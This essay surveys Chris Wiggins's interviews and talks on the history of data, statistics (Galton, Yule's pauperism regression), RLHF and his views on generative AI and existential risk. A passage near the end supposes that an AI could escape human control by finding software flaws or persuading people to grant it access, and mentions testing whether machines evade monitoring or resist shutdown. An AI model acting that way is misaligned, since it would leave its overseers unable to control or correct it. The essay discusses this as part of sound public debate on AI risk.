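# Chris Wiggins on data, power and AI: his interviews and talks since "How Data Happened"

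## The book, its two authors and the record of their talks

Chris Wiggins is an applied mathematician at Columbia University. He has also spent more than a decade building machine learning systems (software that learns patterns from examples) for news organisations. Matthew L. Jones is a historian of science who taught at Columbia until 2023 and then moved to Princeton. They wrote *How Data Happened*, a history of how people have used data since the late eighteenth century to argue about what is true and to run states and businesses. W. W. Norton published it in March 2023, and Wiggins has discussed it on podcasts and in lectures since then, at first often with Jones and later mostly without him.

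Wiggins argues, roughly, that people make data by choosing what to count and what to throw away, and that people then treat the numbers as plain fact. Whoever holds a great deal of data gains power over those who do not. In the 1970s, he says, Americans feared the power their government gained from data. Today private companies hold most of this power and face far fewer checks than governments do, and some of those companies are building artificial intelligence (AI).

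### From a dinner to a book

Wiggins earned his doctorate in theoretical physics at Princeton. He worked on biological problems from the start of his graduate studies in 1993, at first using the methods of physics. In 1995, scientists sequenced the first complete genome of a free-living organism. By the time he finished his doctorate, he told the data science podcast SuperDataScience in *How Data Happened* (2023), biologists had gone from merely tolerating quantitative outsiders to looking for them. That change led him into computational biology, where he applies machine learning to biological data. The New York Times made him its chief data scientist in January 2014, as Evarts reported in *NY Times Taps Prof. Wiggins as Chief Data Scientist* (2014). His team there built recommendation engines, the model used to set when a reader reaches the paywall, and advertising products based on the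 mood of an article instead of tracking its reader.

Jones had studied much earlier periods. The University of Notre Dame (2023) listed two of his earlier books when it announced his talk that April, one book on calculating machines from Pascal to Babbage and another on Descartes, Pascal and Leibniz. In the spring of 2013 he lectured at Columbia on the history of machine learning. Wiggins, who worked in the field but had no training in its history, went to listen. The next year both taught in a summer programme on data journalism.

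The course began with a dinner conversation in November 2015. Jones was living in a student residence as a faculty mentor, and he and Wiggins talked about data with a group of undergraduates, about half of them engineers and half from Columbia College, the university's liberal arts college. At the end, the students told the two men to teach a class on it. Wiggins thought the idea was crazy because he worked in engineering and Jones in the humanities. A year later, Columbia offered to sponsor courses that spanned two schools, and they applied.

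"Data: Past, Present, and Future" began in early 2017 as a seminar with its own four-letter course code, because no existing code combined history and applied mathematics. Columbia News visited the class for *Collaboratory@Columbia to Embed Data Literacy Throughout Curriculum* (2017) and heard Wiggins tell students to ask who pays for a survey and what they want from it. "It's difficult to do statistical analysis that's not poisoned by one's own beliefs," he said, stating what would be the book's thesis six years later. The seminar grew into a large lecture, and its subject broadened. On Data Radicals, a podcast by the software company Alation, Wiggins recalled that he and Jones had planned a history of data science and that the students pushed them to explain how data had come to shape everybody's lives. He and Jones taught the course together until 2023. Columbia University's *Data*, a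 course listing, lists M. Whitman in Jones's place.

Jones and Wiggins wrote much of the book in shared online documents during the pandemic. Jones worked until two or three in the morning, and Wiggins started at about four.

Part one runs from 1770, when the word "statistics" entered English, meaning statecraft, to the Second World War, and follows how statistics became an academic field. Part two begins with the wartime codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England and treats data as an engineering problem that intelligence agencies paid to solve before industry took it up. Part three covers the present-day fight over data ethics, the internet's dependence on advertising, and the contest for power among companies, states and ordinary people. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *A History of Data from the Age of Reason*, Wiggins explained how the first two parts connect. In part one, he said,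 data has power because people use it to argue for what is true, while in part two "data is the power itself".

### What Wiggins means by "political"

Wiggins often calls data political. By politics he means the dynamics of power, or who can do what to whom, rather than voting and parties.

Wiggins borrowed the idea from Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer who addressed an essay to his own profession after Edward Snowden disclosed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. Rogaway argued that cryptography "rearranges power" by changing who can do what, and is therefore inherently political. Wiggins makes the same argument about data science. *Data, Truth, and Power* (Mhando, 2023) reports that he did so at the book's Columbia launch on 27 March 2023, describing the idea as something he and many other technologists had come to realise over the previous six or seven years. He credited Rogaway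 by name that summer and was still using the same definition of politics in late 2024.

The definition is very wide. Wiggins grants that many capabilities rearrange power, and a railway or a lock would qualify as easily as an algorithm, so fitting the definition is not evidence against any particular system. His account of how harm occurs is more useful. He says it is often probabilistic, as when two people visit the same website and only one of them sees something false or malicious. It is also often invisible. Anyone can see that a car crash was bad, but it may take a careful statistical study to show that an algorithm hurt anybody. If that is right, the people able to do such studies have a duty that others cannot easily take over. Wiggins drew this conclusion for an audience of data scientists, and he dislikes hearing them say that ethics is not their job.

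### The appearances of 2023

The first interview also covers the book most fully. Justin Hendrix, who edits Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit outlet on technology and democracy, discussed all three parts with both authors for readers interested in policy. He posted the conversation on 19 March 2023, two days before the book was published. In it he refers to President Biden's State of the Union address of 7 February as "the other night", so they recorded it shortly after that date, before the release of GPT-4. Jones gives his clearest explanation here of why a historian would study this subject, which is that looking back shows that things could have gone otherwise.

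The data journalist Julia Angwin moderated the Columbia launch, before a largely home crowd. Wiggins gave an etymology there that he has found useful: "data" comes from the Latin for "given", and something given "doesn't really invite critique".

Two more podcast episodes came out on 18 May 2023. Future Hindsight's *People Power and AI* (2023) is for citizens who want to take part in public life. Its host, Mila Atmos, interviewed both authors just after Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, resigned from Google to speak about the dangers of AI, and she opened by asking whether machines would come to dominate people. Unlike the earlier episodes, this one includes the authors' answer on existential risk and their advice on what an individual can do. Profisee's *How Data Happened with Chris Wiggins* (2023), an episode of the CDO Matters podcast, is for chief data officers, and Wiggins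 appeared alone. He discussed copyright, general AI and whether a company can measure its own ethics. He thought it could, crudely, for instance by tracking what share of its models go through an ethical review. He also mentioned trying out Bard, Google's chatbot, so the episode was recorded in late March at the earliest.

In mid-July, Wiggins spoke in a Manhattan coffee shop for Columbia Business School. Cox (2023), in *How Data Happened*, quotes him as saying that AI is "a moving target" and reports his point that the term has meant different things to different communities. He called the large literature on what is wrong with the internet "dumpster fire-ology" and said the last chapter of the book was meant to offer solutions instead.

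The SuperDataScience episode came out on 8 August, but Wiggins recorded it live at the New York R Conference, a meeting for users of the statistical language R. An audience member asked about The New York Times closing its sports desk that week, so he must have recorded it close to 10 July. The episode is the best source on the origins of the course and on Rogaway. In it, Wiggins also distinguishes the history from his other recent book, *Data Science in Context*, a more technical work written with Alfred Spector, Peter Norvig and Jeannette Wing. The history describes a battle over what ethics means, while *Data Science in Context* argues for one definition, based on the principles that govern American research on human subjects.

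On 29 November, the two authors gave a talk in Los Angeles, the first in a new initiative on neuroscience, narrative and AI (UCLA, *Can Humans Think?*, 2023). The title applies Alan Turing's question about machines to humans.

### From "age of algorithms" to "age of AI"

The book's subtitle is *A History from the Age of Reason to the Age of Algorithms*. The lecture had the same subtitle at first, and still did on 9 June 2023 in the announcement for the Network Science Institute's *How Data Happened* (2023). By 29 May 2024, when Wiggins spoke at Northeastern University in Boston, the lecture's subtitle ended with "the Age of AI".

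The change is fairly small. The abstract in the Northeastern announcement, the Institute for Experiential AI's *How Data Happened* (2024), opens with the same sentence as the previous year's, including a stray extra word. Wiggins's slides for *How Data Happened* (2024) have "the (new) age of AI" at the front and still have "the age of algorithms" at the back. In between, they follow the book chapter by chapter, with several stops to show how much the meanings of "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" have changed since 1955. Northeastern University's news story, *What's the history of artificial intelligence?*, misdates the starting point to 1700; the slides have 1770. The story is still worth reading for the conversation after the lecture, in which Wiggins said that power now lies with private companies and that "unchecked power is a concern".

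Wiggins gave several talks that season. Columbia Engineering's *What's the History Behind AI?* (2024) lists a keynote at a symposium in Milwaukee, which more than 700 people attended in person or online, and three sessions at the AI Summit in London. He also gave a fireside chat at RevX London on 13 June. Domino's *How to make responsible AI happen* (2024) provides only an abstract of the chat. The abstract describes data as "a weapon of truth and power". The University of Chicago's *How data happened* announces another lecture under the new title. The announcement is undated, but it still places Wiggins at The New York Times, so the talk dates from between the second half of 2023 and early 2026.

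The Data Radicals interview is the main source for Wiggins's views on generative AI, the models that produce text and images. Alation (2024) released it on 18 December, but it was probably recorded in early October. Wiggins mentions a company raising $6 billion "this week" at a valuation of $157 billion, which fits OpenAI's funding round of that time. He also discusses how human raters shape chatbots, the uneven abilities of AI, and the singularity, the supposed point at which humans can no longer control machines.

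### New posts in 2026

Wiggins left The New York Times in 2026 and in April became head of machine learning and AI science at CNN, a new position. According to Columbia Engineering's *Wiggins Takes on New Leadership and Research Roles in AI* (2026), he oversees engineers and data scientists who use AI to personalise what people see, support editors and increase revenue from subscriptions and advertising. His job includes advertising even though he blames the combination of advertising and data for many of the problems he describes. He acknowledged a similar interest in 2023, when the host of CDO Matters asked him about alternatives to advertising that depends on surveillance. He named subscriptions and added that he was biased because he worked at the Times.

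He kept his professorship, and since the spring he has also advised the dean of Columbia College on AI strategy. The University of Edinburgh has made him a visiting professor for 2026 to 2029. He will work there with the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and help lead a publicly funded project on "Foundation Models, the Agentic Economy and the Material Sociology of AI". Foundation models are large general-purpose models that others build on, and "agentic economy" means commerce in which AI agents act for people and firms.

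The latest interview, Columbia College's *Chris Wiggins CC’93 Lends His Expertise as AI Adviser* (2026), dates from 2 June and is mostly about teaching. Wiggins finds that AI saves a great deal of effort in writing code, a problem that others have solved and documented many times. But he says the point of assigning an essay is "for the writing to change the writer", which doesn't happen when a student hands the job to a machine. Instructors therefore have to design assignments that do not reward this. He connects the problem to an older one, an economy that has devoted about twenty years and enormous sums to interrupting people's attention.

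### Where the record thins out

| Date | Appearance | Speakers | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March 2023 | Tech Policy Press (Hendrix) | both | edited transcript |
| 27 March 2023 | Columbia launch (Mhando) | both | report with quotations |
| 18 May 2023 | Future Hindsight | both | transcript |
| 18 May 2023 | CDO Matters (Profisee) | Wiggins | transcript without speakers' names |
| mid-July 2023 | Columbia Business School (Cox) | Wiggins | report, audio |
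| 8 August 2023 | SuperDataScience | Wiggins | transcript |
| 29 November 2023 | UCLA | both | announcement |
| 29 May 2024 | Northeastern (Institute for Experiential AI) | Wiggins | slides, news story, video highlights |
| 13 June 2024 | RevX London (Domino) | Wiggins | abstract |
| 18 December 2024 | Data Radicals (Alation) | Wiggins | transcript |
| 2 June 2026 | Columbia College | Wiggins | printed interview |

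The only substantial item from the twenty months after the Data Radicals recording is a panel at the London School of Economics on 8 May 2025. Wiggins spoke there alongside Alison Powell, who studies the ethics of data, and Erin Young, who works on technology policy. LSE's *The power of data* (2025) provides 85 minutes of audio and video but no transcript. That period ends with the June 2026 interview, which does not discuss existential risk or how to restrain AI companies.

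The gap in the record starts much earlier for Jones. His last long transcribed remarks appear to be from Future Hindsight, so nearly all his transcribed comments on AI in these conversations date from the first six months after ChatGPT's release.

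## How they use history to question claims made with data

Jones values history because it shows that people could have decided differently. On Future Hindsight in May 2023, he summed up the historian's view of technology as "it ain't necessarily so" and gave privacy law as an example. In the 1970s, American legislators left corporate data outside the strict rules they wrote for government. Most people have forgotten that anyone decided this, so companies' freedom to use personal data seems inevitable.

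Tarnoff (2023) retells the episode in *How Everything Became Data*, his review of the book for The Nation. In 1974 Senator Sam Ervin, who had chaired the Watergate committee, introduced a bill to give Americans control over their personal data, whether a government agency or a company held it. The bill had support in both parties, but businesses hated it, and one credit card company warned that it would raise costs for consumers. Congress narrowed the bill, and the Privacy Act it passed that year applied only to the federal government.

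Jones concludes that people can still change these arrangements. He told Hendrix that ChatGPT depended on lax privacy law, a business model that could bear enormous costs, and much underpaid labour, and that there was "nothing eternal" about these conditions. He also denies that a new technology dictates the laws that follow it. He said on Future Hindsight that a country can adopt the car without cutting a highway across the Bronx.

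Wiggins wants history to "make the present strange", so that people notice how odd some familiar things are. He likes the story of Guinness, which had just sold shares to the public, had plenty of money, and hired scientists to find out which brewing process gave the best or cheapest beer. One of them, William Gosset, published under the name "Student". His work led to the t-test, which estimates whether a difference between two sets of measurements is bigger than chance would usually produce. Medical researchers now use methods from the same tradition to decide whether a vaccine works. Statisticians have disagreed about what such tests are for. Ronald Fisher wanted to know what was true, while Jerzy Neyman thought the aim was to choose what to do. Anyone who knows about that disagreement can ask whether a published result is meant to establish a fact or guide a decision.

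On SuperDataScience, Wiggins also called history a form of "root cause analysis", an engineering term for tracing a failure back to its source. The phrase does not quite fit his own account of the internet economy, which involves several causes. He told the CDO Matters podcast that the internet economy took its present shape because laws, markets, technology and habits happened to come together in the 1990s. He added that "it didn't have to be that way at all", which is also Jones's argument.

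### Galton and Spearman

People tend to think a claim is truer when it has a number attached. As Wiggins described the process to Hendrix, somebody starts with a view of the world, expresses it in the newest mathematics available, and then announces that science has confirmed it.

His earliest example is Adolphe Quetelet, a nineteenth-century Belgian astronomer. Repeated measurements of a planet's position differ slightly, and their average is a good estimate of where the planet really is. Quetelet averaged a country's yearly crime figures in the same way and treated the result as a real property of the country, which Wiggins calls its "crimeiness". But nobody had shown that a country has a fixed amount of crime that exists independently of measurement, as a planet's position does.

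Francis Galton, a cousin of Charles Darwin, took up Quetelet's methods. He worried that Britain had too few outstanding people to run its empire and wanted to breed more of them. One obstacle he noticed was that children tend to be closer to the average than exceptional parents are. Very tall parents, for instance, tend to have children who are tall but shorter than they are. Galton called this "regression", a word scientists now use for the much more general technique of fitting an equation that relates one quantity to others. He also coined "eugenics", his name for improving humanity through selective breeding. Galton already believed that some people were worth more than others, and he couldn't test that belief by measuring how closely children resembled their parents. Many statisticians learn only about the regression, and Wiggins said on Profisee's podcast that leaving out the eugenics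 would be a kind of lie by omission.

Earlier researchers had tried and failed to measure intelligence by the size of people's skulls. Charles Spearman, a British psychologist, used students' grades instead. He found that students who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others, so a single number could summarise much of a student's record. Wiggins accepts this finding but objects to Spearman's conclusion that the number measured something real inside the student, a general intelligence that Spearman thought of as a kind of mental energy. Good schools or wealthy parents could also raise a student's grades in every subject, and the grades alone cannot rule that out. Wiggins adds that Spearman's method gave high scores to people who had done well in classics, including Spearman himself.

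### Yule and the paupers

In *An Investigation into the Causes of Changes in Pauperism in England* (June 1899), Yule tried to explain why the number of paupers had changed more in some places than in others. Local officials supported some paupers in poorhouses and gave others help outside them, known as out-relief. As Wiggins told it on CDO Matters, Yule found that regions that gave more help had more poor people and concluded that the help was causing the poverty.

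Yule was more careful than that. The statistician David Freedman goes through the calculation in *Linear Statistical Models for Causation*. Yule compared changes between censuses and allowed for changes in population and in the proportion of old people. For the London districts from 1871 to 1881 he arrived at this equation, in which every change is a percentage:

change in paupers = 13.19 + 0.755 × change in out-relief ratio − 0.022 × change in proportion of old people − 0.322 × change in population

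The out-relief ratio is the number of paupers outside the poorhouse divided by the number inside. In Kensington the ratio fell by 95 per cent, while the proportion of old people rose by 4 per cent and the population by 36 per cent. From these changes, Yule's equation gives a 70 per cent fall in paupers, and the actual fall was 73 per cent. Yule took the large positive coefficient on the out-relief ratio, 0.755, as a sign that out-relief produced paupers.

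Even an equation that fits the data perfectly does not show which variable influences the other. The invented figures below describe four parishes of equal size, each with a poorhouse that holds 100 people.

| Invented parish | In the poorhouse | Helped outside | Out-relief ratio | All paupers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 100 | 20 | 0.2 | 120 |
| Barton | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 150 |
| Corfield | 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 200 |
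| Denham | 100 | 200 | 2.0 | 300 |

The correlation between the ratio and the number of paupers is perfect. Suppose that relief causes poverty. Each parish has 100 people who cannot support themselves, but Denham's officials hand out money freely, and 200 people who could have worked take it instead. Now suppose that poverty causes relief. Denham's mill has closed and left 300 people destitute. Once the poorhouse is full, the officials help the other 200 at home. Both explanations fit every number in the table. Comparing changes over time, as Yule did, does not remove the problem, because the four rows could just as well be four successive years in one parish.

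Even abolishing out-relief might not show which story was right. In these statistics a pauper was a person receiving relief, so Denham's count would drop from 300 to 100 whether the other 200 people went back to work or were left with nothing to live on.

Freedman raises further problems with the real data. The economist Arthur Pigou thought that well-run parishes were both building poorhouses and reducing poverty, in which case good management would explain both trends. The figure of 0.755 also fell to 0.324 in the following decade, so it didn't reflect a fixed law of how relief works. Yule knew about some of the difficulties. In footnote 25 he wrote: "Strictly speaking, for 'due to' read 'associated with'." Freedman concludes that Yule withdrew all his causal claims with that sentence.

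Yule returned to the example in his textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*. If we blame pauperism on lax administration, he wrote, we presumably mean either that pauperism rose as administration became lax, or that it would fall if administration became stricter. A regression can support the first claim, which describes the past. But before cutting anyone's relief, officials needed to know whether the second was true, because it predicts what a new policy would do.

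The paper still has value. Plewis (2018), in *Multiple regression, longitudinal data and welfare in the 19th century*, calls it a landmark in social statistics for applying multiple regression to data that did not come from an experiment. Wiggins draws a fairly modest lesson from it. He said a model can predict new cases that resemble the ones used to build it, but often cannot predict the effect of doing something nobody has tried before.

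### From "cooked" data to chatbots

Wiggins concludes from this history that data are never raw; people have always "cooked" them, he said on SuperDataScience. They decide what to collect, what to throw away, how to label what they keep, and later which product to build from it. He calls these subjective design choices. He thinks no one can avoid them, and asks only that data scientists be honest about the ones they make.

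Tarnoff takes a good example from the book, the crime rate, which depends on what the law counts as a crime, where the police patrol and what they write down. A police department may then use the figures to train software that predicts where crimes will happen. The department sends more officers to the neighbourhoods that already had the most recorded crime, and those officers record more of it.

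In 2024, Satyen Sangani, who hosts Data Radicals, suggested to Wiggins that the newest models might remove some human bias, because they learn from enormous amounts of ordinary text and nobody sorts it into columns or picks out the features that matter. Wiggins replied, according to Alation's transcript, that the choices had moved elsewhere, and pointed to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers that people prefer.

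RLHF begins with a language model that has learned to predict the next word in a text. That alone does not make it a useful assistant, because it may continue a question with another question. The developer therefore writes a list of rules for judging answers, which Wiggins calls a code book. The model produces two answers to the same request, and a human rater who has studied the rules picks the better one. Raters do this many thousands of times.

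The developer then uses the raters' choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. In the usual version, if the two answers score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

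The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer's software adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that stops the language model from drifting too far from the original. Without this penalty, it may learn to produce odd text that scores well but no rater would like.

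Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord can keep her deposit, and a rater has to choose between an answer that gives a direct opinion and one that tells her to consult a lawyer. A rater whose rules put caution first will choose the second. After training on many similar choices, the chatbot recommends lawyers to millions of people who have never seen the rules. The developer could not have decided from data alone whether to put caution ahead of directness. Developers also train models with ratings from other models, or with tasks whose answers a program can check, but someone still has to write the criteria and choose the tasks.

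Wiggins is right that human judgement goes into these products. He also said that presenting them as free of it is "illusory", though he did not name a company that does so. His point applies to every chatbot trained with RLHF, so it cannot show that one is more slanted than another. Testing that would require changing the rules or the raters and seeing which answers changed.

### What reviewers made of it

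The older cases have the same limit. Galton had ugly reasons for studying heredity, but regression works anyway. Wiggins knows this, and he says that data scientists have jobs because they make subjective choices wisely. Showing that a choice was subjective therefore does not show that it was wrong. A critic has to do more, for instance find another explanation that fits the same figures and leads to a different policy, as in Yule's case.

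Historical parallels need similar care. Wiggins told Hendrix that the way people resolved past contests over data is "totally relevant" to the present ones. That may be so, but a past case can be relevant without being much use for prediction. People grew attached to ELIZA, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s. That is a good reason to expect them to grow attached to its successors, but it is no guide to what those successors can do. Wiggins himself asks what is old and what is new in each new system. He and Jones also picked stories for their contrast with the present. This is a sensible way to plan a course, but nobody could use such a selection to estimate how often statistics mislead. Their examples do include good uses of statistics. Jones told Future Hindsight about Florence Nightingale, who used statistics to campaign for the health of British soldiers.

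Tarnoff makes the most serious criticism. He accepts that people chose the path that data technology took, but calls this "only half the truth", because they chose under pressure from capitalism, empire and war. Readers who forget those pressures may underestimate how hard it will be to change anything. The Ervin bill supports both sides. Congress could have regulated corporate data in 1974, as Jones says, but it dropped companies from the bill under pressure from business, and firms that depend on personal data have grown enormously since. Jones does acknowledge such pressures, and warned Hendrix that powerful interests would like people to draw conclusions the data do not support. Tarnoff's objection therefore applies more to how the book explains the past than to what Wiggins and Jones say about the present.

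Tarnoff also thinks the book links the history of statistics too loosely to the history of computing. Galton's methods survive inside automated systems that reinforce racial inequality, and Tarnoff wanted a fuller account of how that happened. Showing that Galton's work led to a modern algorithm takes much more evidence than drawing a parallel between them.

In *The Data Delusion*, a review of the book for The New Yorker, the historian Jill Lepore (2023) writes that the story in its early chapters was "well-told" by earlier scholars, including Theodore Porter in *Trust in Numbers*. Wiggins says much the same about part one. Lepore is more concerned that people now look for answers only in data, when they could also learn from the facts that historians and lawyers collect, or from religion. She credits the authors with noticing this danger.

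J. Nathan Kutz, an applied mathematician at the University of Washington, defends their approach in AI and Faith's *Book review of How Data Happened*, arguing that historical evidence is often a better starting point for ethics than abstract principles. He concludes from the history that bad actors manipulate data to serve an agenda. That describes some of the history, but it does not fit Yule well. Yule published his doubts along with his method, but a reader who missed the footnote could still have concluded that relief made people poor.

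Wiggins and Jones do not want people to give up on statistics. Jones told Hendrix that many past critics of bad statistics were not against science. He gave the example of the Black American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who answered a very influential writer "on purely statistical terms". The writer was evidently Frederick Hoffman, whose story is in the book. Lepore describes how the Prudential insurance company, which had refused to insure Black Americans, hired Hoffman to defend it against the charge of discrimination. In 1896 he argued that Black Americans' higher death rates proved they were inferior. Du Bois replied that people who suffer discrimination die earlier because of it, so Hoffman had mistaken an effect for a cause. Lepore writes that Du Bois argued "in vain". Tarnoff adds that Hoffman's conclusion helped to cause the deaths he was counting, since families without insurance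 fell into poverty when a breadwinner died.

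## What Wiggins says about generative AI and the risk of losing control

Wiggins approaches ChatGPT through its history, as he does Galton's regression or Yule's work on paupers. He told Hendrix in early 2023 that when a new technology feels overwhelming, it is useful to ask what is old about it and what is new.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built the chatbot ELIZA in the mid-1960s. The program looked for a keyword in what the user had typed and turned the user's words into a reply. Someone who wrote that she was unhappy at work might be asked how long she had been unhappy there. Wiggins told Hendrix that ELIZA began as a satire of artificial intelligence, although Weizenbaum described its best-known version as a parody of a psychotherapist. On Alation's podcast in October 2024, Wiggins said Weizenbaum was surprised and disappointed when people felt an emotional connection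 to a program with a couple of rules and a little randomness.

Wiggins also sees parallels to the present in Alan Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think. In his reading, Turing believed that a computer could do what we think of as thinking if it had far more memory than any machine of the time. Turing guessed that about a billion bits, roughly 125 megabytes, would let a machine pass as human fairly often in a five-minute written conversation, and he expected engineers to supply that much memory. But Wiggins's reading leaves out that Turing thought the problem was "mainly one of programming" and suggested building a simple machine and teaching it as one teaches a child. The idea of teaching a machine has held up very well, though Turing seems to have guessed low on memory. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 bits each, they fill 2.8 trillion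 bits, 2,800 times Turing's guess.

Wiggins said on the podcast that generative AI is new mostly in its scale. For decades AI researchers had no web to collect text from. Now people post enormous amounts of writing and pictures in public, which is a change in norms as much as in technology, and investors pay for the computers that process it. Better model designs have helped too, but he found it "humbling" how much of the progress came from adding data and computing power. Researchers call the pattern behind this "scaling laws", meaning that a model's errors in predicting text fall at a fairly steady rate as developers add more of both.

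### Predicting the next word

A language model estimates how likely each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. On Future Hindsight, Wiggins compared training such a model to fitting a straight line through points on a graph. Someone chooses a formula with adjustable numbers, and a computer changes the numbers until the formula matches the examples.

The simplest language model only needs counts of which words follow which. If "the" appears four times in a tiny collection of text, followed twice by "cat", once by "dog" and once by "mat", a program can give "cat" a probability of 50 per cent after "the" and the other two 25 per cent each. It can then write new text by drawing words at those odds. In his slides for the Northeastern lecture, Wiggins traces the approach to Claude Shannon, the Bell Labs mathematician who founded information theory. He calls Shannon's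 1945 imitation of English a "small language model" and quotes an assessment that it was "sufficiently close to English for many cryptographic purposes".

Counting fails with longer passages. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion pairs, and most runs of twenty words have never appeared before. A neural network replaces the table of counts with a formula that can give sensible odds even for new passages. In training, the computer takes the probability *p* that the formula gave to the actual next word and calculates a penalty of −ln(*p*). The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 50 per cent and 4.6 for a probability of 1 per cent. The computer then adjusts the formula's numbers slightly to reduce the penalty and moves on to the next example. For a large model, it does this over trillions of words and parts of words.

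Wiggins says that from 1955 until about the mid-1990s, most AI researchers thought learning from data was the wrong approach. They hoped to work out how people think and write it down as rules. He likes to cite a 1983 essay by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, titled "Why Should Machines Learn?" Simon pointed out that people learn very slowly, whereas anyone can copy a finished program in moments. If experts already know how to do something, why not program their knowledge directly?

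Wiggins explained on Profisee's podcast why this went badly. Programmers had to interview experts and turn everything the experts did into brittle rules, but people often don't know why they make a decision and invent a reason afterwards. On Future Hindsight he called the rule-based approach a failure compared with learning from data. By October 2024 he had softened this view a little, saying it wasn't clear that the earlier researchers had been wrong at the time, because they had no way to gather and move so much data.

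He also said on Future Hindsight that prediction from data often involves "very little understanding of the world". Fortune (2026) reports that the writer Robert Wright came to a different view after trying GPT-4 in 2023. Wright described an elaborate situation involving a student and a professor and asked what the student would feel at the end, and GPT-4's answer was "schadenfreude". With a 2018 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton in mind, Wright concluded that a neural network partly reverse-engineers the human mind.

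One good answer is weak evidence, since the model was trained on a great many stories about students and professors. But Wright's conclusion rests on a sound idea. A formula that captures something about rivalry will be better at predicting the word that follows "When she heard that her rival had failed, she felt", so training favors it. A model can therefore learn about the world by predicting text, and Wiggins's phrase describes what the programmers put into the model better than what it learns.

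People understand much less about how a trained model reaches its answers. Wiggins used embeddings to show Alation's audience how data scientists trade understanding for speed. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model produces to represent a document, a picture or a recording, and similar items get similar lists. Suppose a newspaper wants to predict which comments its moderators will reject. In the past, a data scientist had to decide what to measure, perhaps the number of insults and capital letters, and could see afterwards how much each one mattered. With embeddings, she can skip that work and may have a good predictor by the end of the day. But if the 417th number in the list has a large weight, she still doesn't know which features of a comment matter.

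This was a big change for Wiggins. In computational biology, he said, a clever choice of what to measure often separated a very good paper from a merely fine one. He thinks embeddings leave "no interpretability whatsoever". That is slightly too strong, because researchers can sometimes match patterns in the numbers in an embedding to recognisable ideas, though they are still far from fully explaining any large model.

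### Agreed tasks and uneven abilities

On the podcast CDO Matters in spring 2023, Wiggins defined general AI as a system that can emulate any aspect of human intelligence. He didn't know many people who would say that anyone had built one. He called the question of whether a machine is really intelligent "a little poetic" and preferred to follow Turing, who replaced "Can machines think?" with a game in which a questioner exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Wiggins said people should agree on some tasks and see whether the machine can do them. GPT-4, for example, could already pass the bar exam.

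This makes some arguments much shorter, but it also creates a difficulty, because exams are designed for people. A person who passes the bar exam can almost certainly keep track of which documents a client has sent, but a model that passes may not be able to, so someone has to test that separately.

Wiggins calls this unevenness "jaggedness". He says that for decades computers have done some things much better than people expect and others much worse. He cites the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who compared AI research to alchemy in a 1965 paper and later wrote *What Computers Can't Do* and, twenty years after that, *What Computers Still Can't Do*. Wiggins adds that the surprise depends on us, because once a computer can do something, people tend to decide that it was trivial and never really counted as intelligence. He was still describing jaggedness in June 2026, when he told Columbia College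 that students quickly discover that a tool good at one thing may be bad at another.

Jaggedness came up on Data Radicals because the host, Satyen Sangani, had asked when the singularity would arrive. Sangani suggested that it seemed close to some people because developers could now combine next-word prediction with reinforcement learning. Wiggins had just explained the difference between the two. A hospital that gives every patient the same medicine can hire statisticians to predict who will recover, but a doctor needs to know which medicine to give to whom. Reinforcement learning addresses the doctor's problem, with software that tries actions, observes the results and learns to choose those that lead to the best outcome. Wiggins said he was "not bullish on the singularity arriving anytime soon" but was not making any bets.

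His caution about dates is reasonable, but jaggedness does little to support it. The term describes how uneven a machine's abilities are at one moment, not how fast they are improving. A system could remain hopeless at some ordinary tasks and still be better than people at those that could help it escape human control, such as finding flaws in software or persuading somebody to grant it access. Wiggins's preference for agreed tasks would be useful here, because researchers can test whether a machine evades monitoring or resists being switched off instead of debating whether it wants power. He did not apply this method to the question of control in these interviews.

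His remark on CDO Matters about the limits of prediction also bears on the singularity. He explained that it is easier to fill a gap between points on a curve than to predict where the curve goes next. He was talking about statistical models, and reinforcement learning partly avoids the problem because the software gathers new data by acting. But people should also be cautious in their forecasts about AI, whether they expect a takeover or rule one out.

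### The exchange about Geoffrey Hinton

Wiggins and Jones gave their fullest answers on existential risk in May 2023, soon after Hinton's resignation, when Mila Atmos asked them on Future Hindsight whether we were looking at "AI domination of humans".

Wiggins thought AI was unlikely to become autonomous in a way that would subvert human control "in our lifetime", because people draft, create, deploy and maintain it. He then turned to the "real and present problems" that automated decision systems cause. He said few of those problems affect chief executives or scientists as celebrated as Hinton.

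Jones warned against confusing the problem of humanity's end with the harm that automated decision systems do to real people and communities now, or will do very soon. He thought it important that the public was discussing AI at all, but worried that people were often talking about the wrong things.

Later in the interview, Atmos asked what they made of Hinton's resignation. Wiggins was struck by how many people had read about it. He said one can imagine "futuristic Terminator scenarios" in which an AI is more intelligent than its designers and has power over them, but that it was much easier to look at what algorithms were already doing. He said they were making inequality worse and operating in ways that people could not understand or easily challenge, even when governments used them. He added that many scholars and activists had looked critically at AI for decades. He expected the resignation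 to start more conversations, but doubted that he would focus on the same dangers himself.

Jones defended those earlier critics. Some had worked inside companies like Google, often in very hostile conditions, and others were academics far less famous than Hinton. After they had made their case for nearly a decade, he understood why they felt ignored. He still saw a place for talk of existential risk, saying that the more people invoke both kinds of critique, "the richer our discourse can be".

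Wiggins and Jones did not quite agree. Wiggins put present harms first and gave a reason to doubt the other danger. Jones gave no opinion on how likely it was, and wanted people to discuss both problems but keep them distinct. Wiggins's comment about chief executives may explain why some rich and famous people overlook present harms, but it has no bearing on whether Hinton is right. If AI did end humanity, it would also kill the people whom automated decision systems now treat unfairly.

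### Making AI and controlling it

Wiggins doubts that AI will dominate people, mainly because people make it. But AI tools can now write code, and Wiggins himself finds them very helpful for this, so people do not have to write every part of an AI system by hand.

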